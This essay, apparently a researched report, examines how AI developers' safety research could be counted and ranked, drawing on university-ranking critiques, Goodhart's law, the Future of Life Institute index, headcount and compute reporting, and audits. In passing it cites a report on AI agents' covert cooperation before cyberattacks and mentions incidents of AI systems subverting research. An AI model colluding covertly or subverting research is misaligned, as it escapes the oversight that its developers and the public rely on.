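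CWTS recommends ignoring small differences between universities, and says that judging uncertainty is largely a matter of intuition. Leydesdorff (2017), in *Thirteen Dutch universities and ten principles in the Leiden Ranking 2017*, replied that intuition can be wrong. Most people in the Netherlands think of the country's universities as roughly equal. But when Leydesdorff compared their shares of highly cited papers, the universities fell into two groups, with significantly lower scores outside the west of the country. When he applied a different statistical method to the previous year's data, only one university changed groups.

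Waltman, Wouters and van Eck criticize university rankings but want to keep them. Their last rule is "Handle with care, but don't discard", because rankings can give managers, funders and students an international comparison they would otherwise lack. The three researchers produce a ranking themselves, so they are not neutral. But people would compare universities even without rankings, and would probably rely more on reputation, which is harder to check.

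Others at Leiden are more sceptical. Van Leeuwen and van Vree (2025), in *Benchmarking in research evaluations*, argue that quantitative comparisons are usually inappropriate in evaluations of Dutch research units. A unit knows how it collected its own data but rarely knows how the units it compares itself with collected theirs. Field normalisation also can't correct for work that is missing from the database. International journals carry 80–85% of physicists' publications, for example, while historians publish many books that the databases leave out.

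Van Leeuwen and van Vree also consider it unethical to use another unit's data without its consent. That concern is reasonable for internal university records, but it is a weak objection to counting papers that a company has chosen to publish. Their point about unequal data is a stronger objection to ranking developers, because a company that publishes on its own blog is in a similar position to the historians.

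### Universities that leave

Some universities have stopped cooperating with rankings. Utrecht University stopped sending data to Times Higher Education in 2023. The University of Zurich followed in 2024, complaining that rankings can lead universities to publish more papers instead of better ones. Sorbonne University announced in 2025 that it would leave too.

Other critics have tried to improve rankings. Universities of the Netherlands' report *Ranking the university* came from an expert group that included two people who help produce rankings. Van Eck, Visser and Waltman cite it as one of several calls for more transparency, and link those calls to CWTS's 2023 decision to launch an open-data version of its ranking.

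A university can withdraw from a ranking only if the ranking depends on data the university supplies. It can't leave the Leiden Ranking, which takes its data from a citation database. Similarly, a developer can refuse to answer a survey, but it can change a count of its papers only by publishing more or fewer of them.

### When a count becomes a target

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. A paper count is informative because researchers usually write papers when they have found something. If the count itself brings rewards, they also have a reason to write papers when they have found very little.

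In a well-known case of citation inflation, the 2010 Times Higher Education ranking placed Alexandria University in Egypt 147th in the world overall and fourth for research influence, which it measured by citations. Most of that influence came from one researcher, who had published more than 300 of his own papers in a journal he edited and cited his earlier work heavily in them. He may not have cared about the university's rank, but the case shows that one person who controls a journal can distort a world ranking.

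Times Higher Education will cap self-citations in the 2028 edition of its ranking and adjust its measures of research quality to protect them from manipulation, according to its *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026). The cap won't stop researchers who agree to cite each other.

An AI developer doesn't need citations to raise its paper count. It could

- split one study into several papers, a practice known as salami publication
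- present short blog posts as papers
- describe work on reliability as safety research
- add an employee to papers that outside researchers were writing anyway.

Small changes in how a developer publishes could alter its rank. If Google DeepMind had split six of its 40 papers in two, it would have tied with Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's count. Stricter counting rules can block some tactics. For example, crediting only the lead organisation makes it pointless to add an employee to somebody else's paper, but a developer could respond by avoiding joint work that it doesn't lead.

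AI tools will probably make it easier to pad publication counts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect automated researchers to work faster than people and produce more experiments for people to review. Some of the extra papers may be valuable, but a count can't distinguish them from padding.

When a developer publishes a useful safety method, most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Stein-Perlman hoped that his public list of safety research would give developers some credit in return and so encourage them to publish more good work. This is a sensible aim, especially since benchmark rankings reward a company for keeping its best methods secret.

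Whether the hope is fulfilled or Goodhart's law applies depends on what the list rewards. If the list shows individual papers and not just a total, readers can notice when three of them describe one experiment. Stein-Perlman also chose papers selectively, which makes padding harder but means developers have to satisfy his judgement of what matters.

### Expert judgement

Expert judgement is the obvious alternative to counting. Ioannidis and colleagues thought highly of it in principle but were scathing about how *Times Higher Education Supplement* collected it. The newspaper asked researchers to name the 30 best universities in their area without giving them performance data, and fewer than 1% of the 190,000 people it contacted replied.

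The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index avoids the worst of this. The institute prepares an evidence sheet for each domain, with its findings on every company for each indicator. Seven reviewers then give letter grades against fixed standards, so every company could in theory get an A. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise and weight the indicators as they see fit, and the institute averages their grades.

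The paper count is one of the 37 indicators. It belongs to the Existential Safety domain, along with a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models that staff use internally, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic, with 46 papers, and OpenAI, with 28, both got a D+ in that domain, while Google DeepMind, with 40, got a D. Some reviewers questioned the value of leading research approaches such as interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention", a concern that a paper count doesn't reflect.

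The effect of the paper count on a company's overall grade is probably small. If reviewers gave the domain's four indicators equal weight, the count would determine

1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24

of the overall grade, since there are six domains. Grades run from 0 to 4.3, so moving from the bottom of the scale to the top on this indicator would add about 0.18 points. Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points. A developer that wanted a better grade would therefore gain little by padding its list of papers, which is a real advantage of using the count this way.

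The method also has weaknesses. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means every reviewer thought the company was mediocre or half gave it an A and half an F. The institute could publish the range of grades without naming the reviewers. Reviewers also know which company they are grading, so its reputation could affect how they read the evidence.

More seriously, experts can judge only the evidence they have. The institute sent a 35-question survey to all nine companies, and five replied (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). Z.ai has no qualifying safety papers and no public plan for monitoring the models its staff use, but it reported in the survey that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity. DeepSeek didn't reply, so it may or may not do the same. The institute admits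 that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify the companies' answers.

Judging the papers themselves would be a more direct way to assess a developer's research. Stein-Perlman gave up on this because he expected too few people to volunteer as scorers, but a funder could pay reviewers. The institute's list has 127 entries. If two experts each spent three hours on every entry, the work would take 762 hours, or about 19 weeks for one person working full time. Finding independent reviewers may be harder, since many of the people who understand the work best work for these companies or collaborate with them.

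### Measures that do not depend on papers

Several proposals would measure what a developer does, whether or not it publishes. One possible measure is the number of its staff who work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reports a rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how many researchers work on each team. HR departments already have these records, and outsiders can estimate some of the figures from public sources such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues want the data mainly to track how far AI is automating AI research, but separate figures for safety teams would also help compare developers.

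Headcounts also depend on what counts as safety work. A company could rename a product team "safety", and someone who trains models with human feedback may be doing safety and product work at once. Automation makes headcounts harder to compare, because a team of 20 with good AI tools might do more than a team of 50 without them.

Measuring computing power, or compute, would capture some of that automated work. Chan and colleagues propose that developers report how they divide their compute among activities such as training, evaluation, experiments and running models for staff or customers. None of these categories is safety research, so a developer would have to separate out the safety experiments. Chan and colleagues think that companies already track their compute closely, but that the information is highly sensitive because it reveals how a company's resources compare with its competitors'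 and how productive its research is. Companies may also classify the same work differently.

Anyone using such figures would have to choose between a share and an amount. Suppose developer A uses 5% of its compute for safety and developer B uses 15%, but A has six times as much compute. If B has 100 units, A has 600, so A uses 30 units for safety and B uses 15. B gives safety a higher priority, but A can run twice as many experiments of the same size. CWTS's rules require rankers to distinguish between these two kinds of measure.

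Companies might be more willing to give sensitive figures to a government in confidence. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for such reporting, and they consider compute use and incidents in which AI systems subvert research to be among the most promising things to report. Meta has said it will give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, as appropriate. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the US government's Super Intelligence Force ordered work on mechanisms for reporting incidents in October 2026.

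Confidential reports would help regulators compare developers more than they would help anyone else. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the data as totals for the whole industry, which would protect companies' secrets but hide the differences between companies. Governments can also be secretive about their own assessments. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading AI models but is not releasing it.

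Audits could give the public a reliable conclusion without revealing the data behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, using secure access to information such as training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and could publish a summary.

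Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company says. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second level, where auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

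Auditing is difficult because qualified auditors are scarce, companies have weak incentives to hire them, and without strict standards an audit could become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor who depends on a developer's fees may also hesitate to criticise it. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from a larger market, although they recommend urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

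An audit could establish what share of a developer's completed safety studies were published, which no paper count shows. If a developer said it had published 60% of the safety studies it completed last year, an auditor could compare its internal project records with its public papers. The proposal doesn't mention using audits this way, but doing so would require the same kind of access.

### A comparison that could be defended

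Until such audits exist, a fair comparison has to rely mostly on published work. It should cover a single topic, such as interpretability, so that differences in what developers study don't distort the results.

The compilers should set their rules before counting. They could include any public paper or post from 2024 or 2025 that reports a new interpretability method or result in enough detail for another researcher to assess it. They would apply the same test whatever the company calls the item and wherever it appears, and would count several posts about one experiment as one item. Each developer would then have a month to point out omissions and errors.

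The compilers would divide the credit for each item equally among its authors and give each developer the shares of its own staff. They would also report the number of items with at least one author from the developer, so readers could see how much the attribution rule matters. Two outside experts would read every item and judge whether it is a substantial advance.

The results for three imaginary developers might look like this:

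| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with at least one author from the developer | 24 | 18 | 9 |
| Credit after dividing each item among its authors | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| Range of that credit under narrower and wider definitions of interpretability | 11–19 | 13–17 | 7–9 |
| Items with public code, data or model weights | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Items that both experts call a substantial advance | 3 | 4 | 3 |
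| Items that only one expert calls a substantial advance | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of completed studies published | Not disclosed | 60%, confirmed by an auditor | Not disclosed |

A has six more items than B in the top row, but the standard error of the difference is √(24 + 18) ≈ 6.5, so the gap could easily be due to luck. Dividing the credit shrinks A's lead to one, and under the narrower definition B leads 13 to 11. It is fairest to say that A and B publish about the same amount of interpretability research.

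C publishes less than either of the other two developers by every definition in the table. Yet the experts agreed that C's nine items included three substantial advances, as many as A's did. These numbers are far too small to prove that C's researchers are better, but they are a good reason to read C's papers.

Different readers would use different rows of the table. A university researcher looking for tools to build on would probably start with B, which releases the most code, data and model weights. A student choosing where to work might care more about the experts' opinions and would want to know which items the experts praised. The compilers should therefore publish the full list of items and the experts' comments with the table.

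The table doesn't show which developer has the safest models or does the most research. B's audited figure shows that it completed more studies than it published, but A and C could have published nearly all of theirs or only a small fraction. The blank entries are still useful because they show what A and C have declined to reveal.

The table leaves out citations because items from late 2025 have had little time to be cited. It also has no overall score, because either A or B could come first depending on how much importance the compilers gave to the number of items and how much to public code, data and model weights.

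Two experts would need about 306 hours in total to read 51 items at three hours each, less than half the time needed for the institute's whole list. The compilers could repeat the exercise for another topic, such as scalable oversight, with experts in that area. If they then added the topics together, they would bring back the mixture they had avoided by choosing a single topic.
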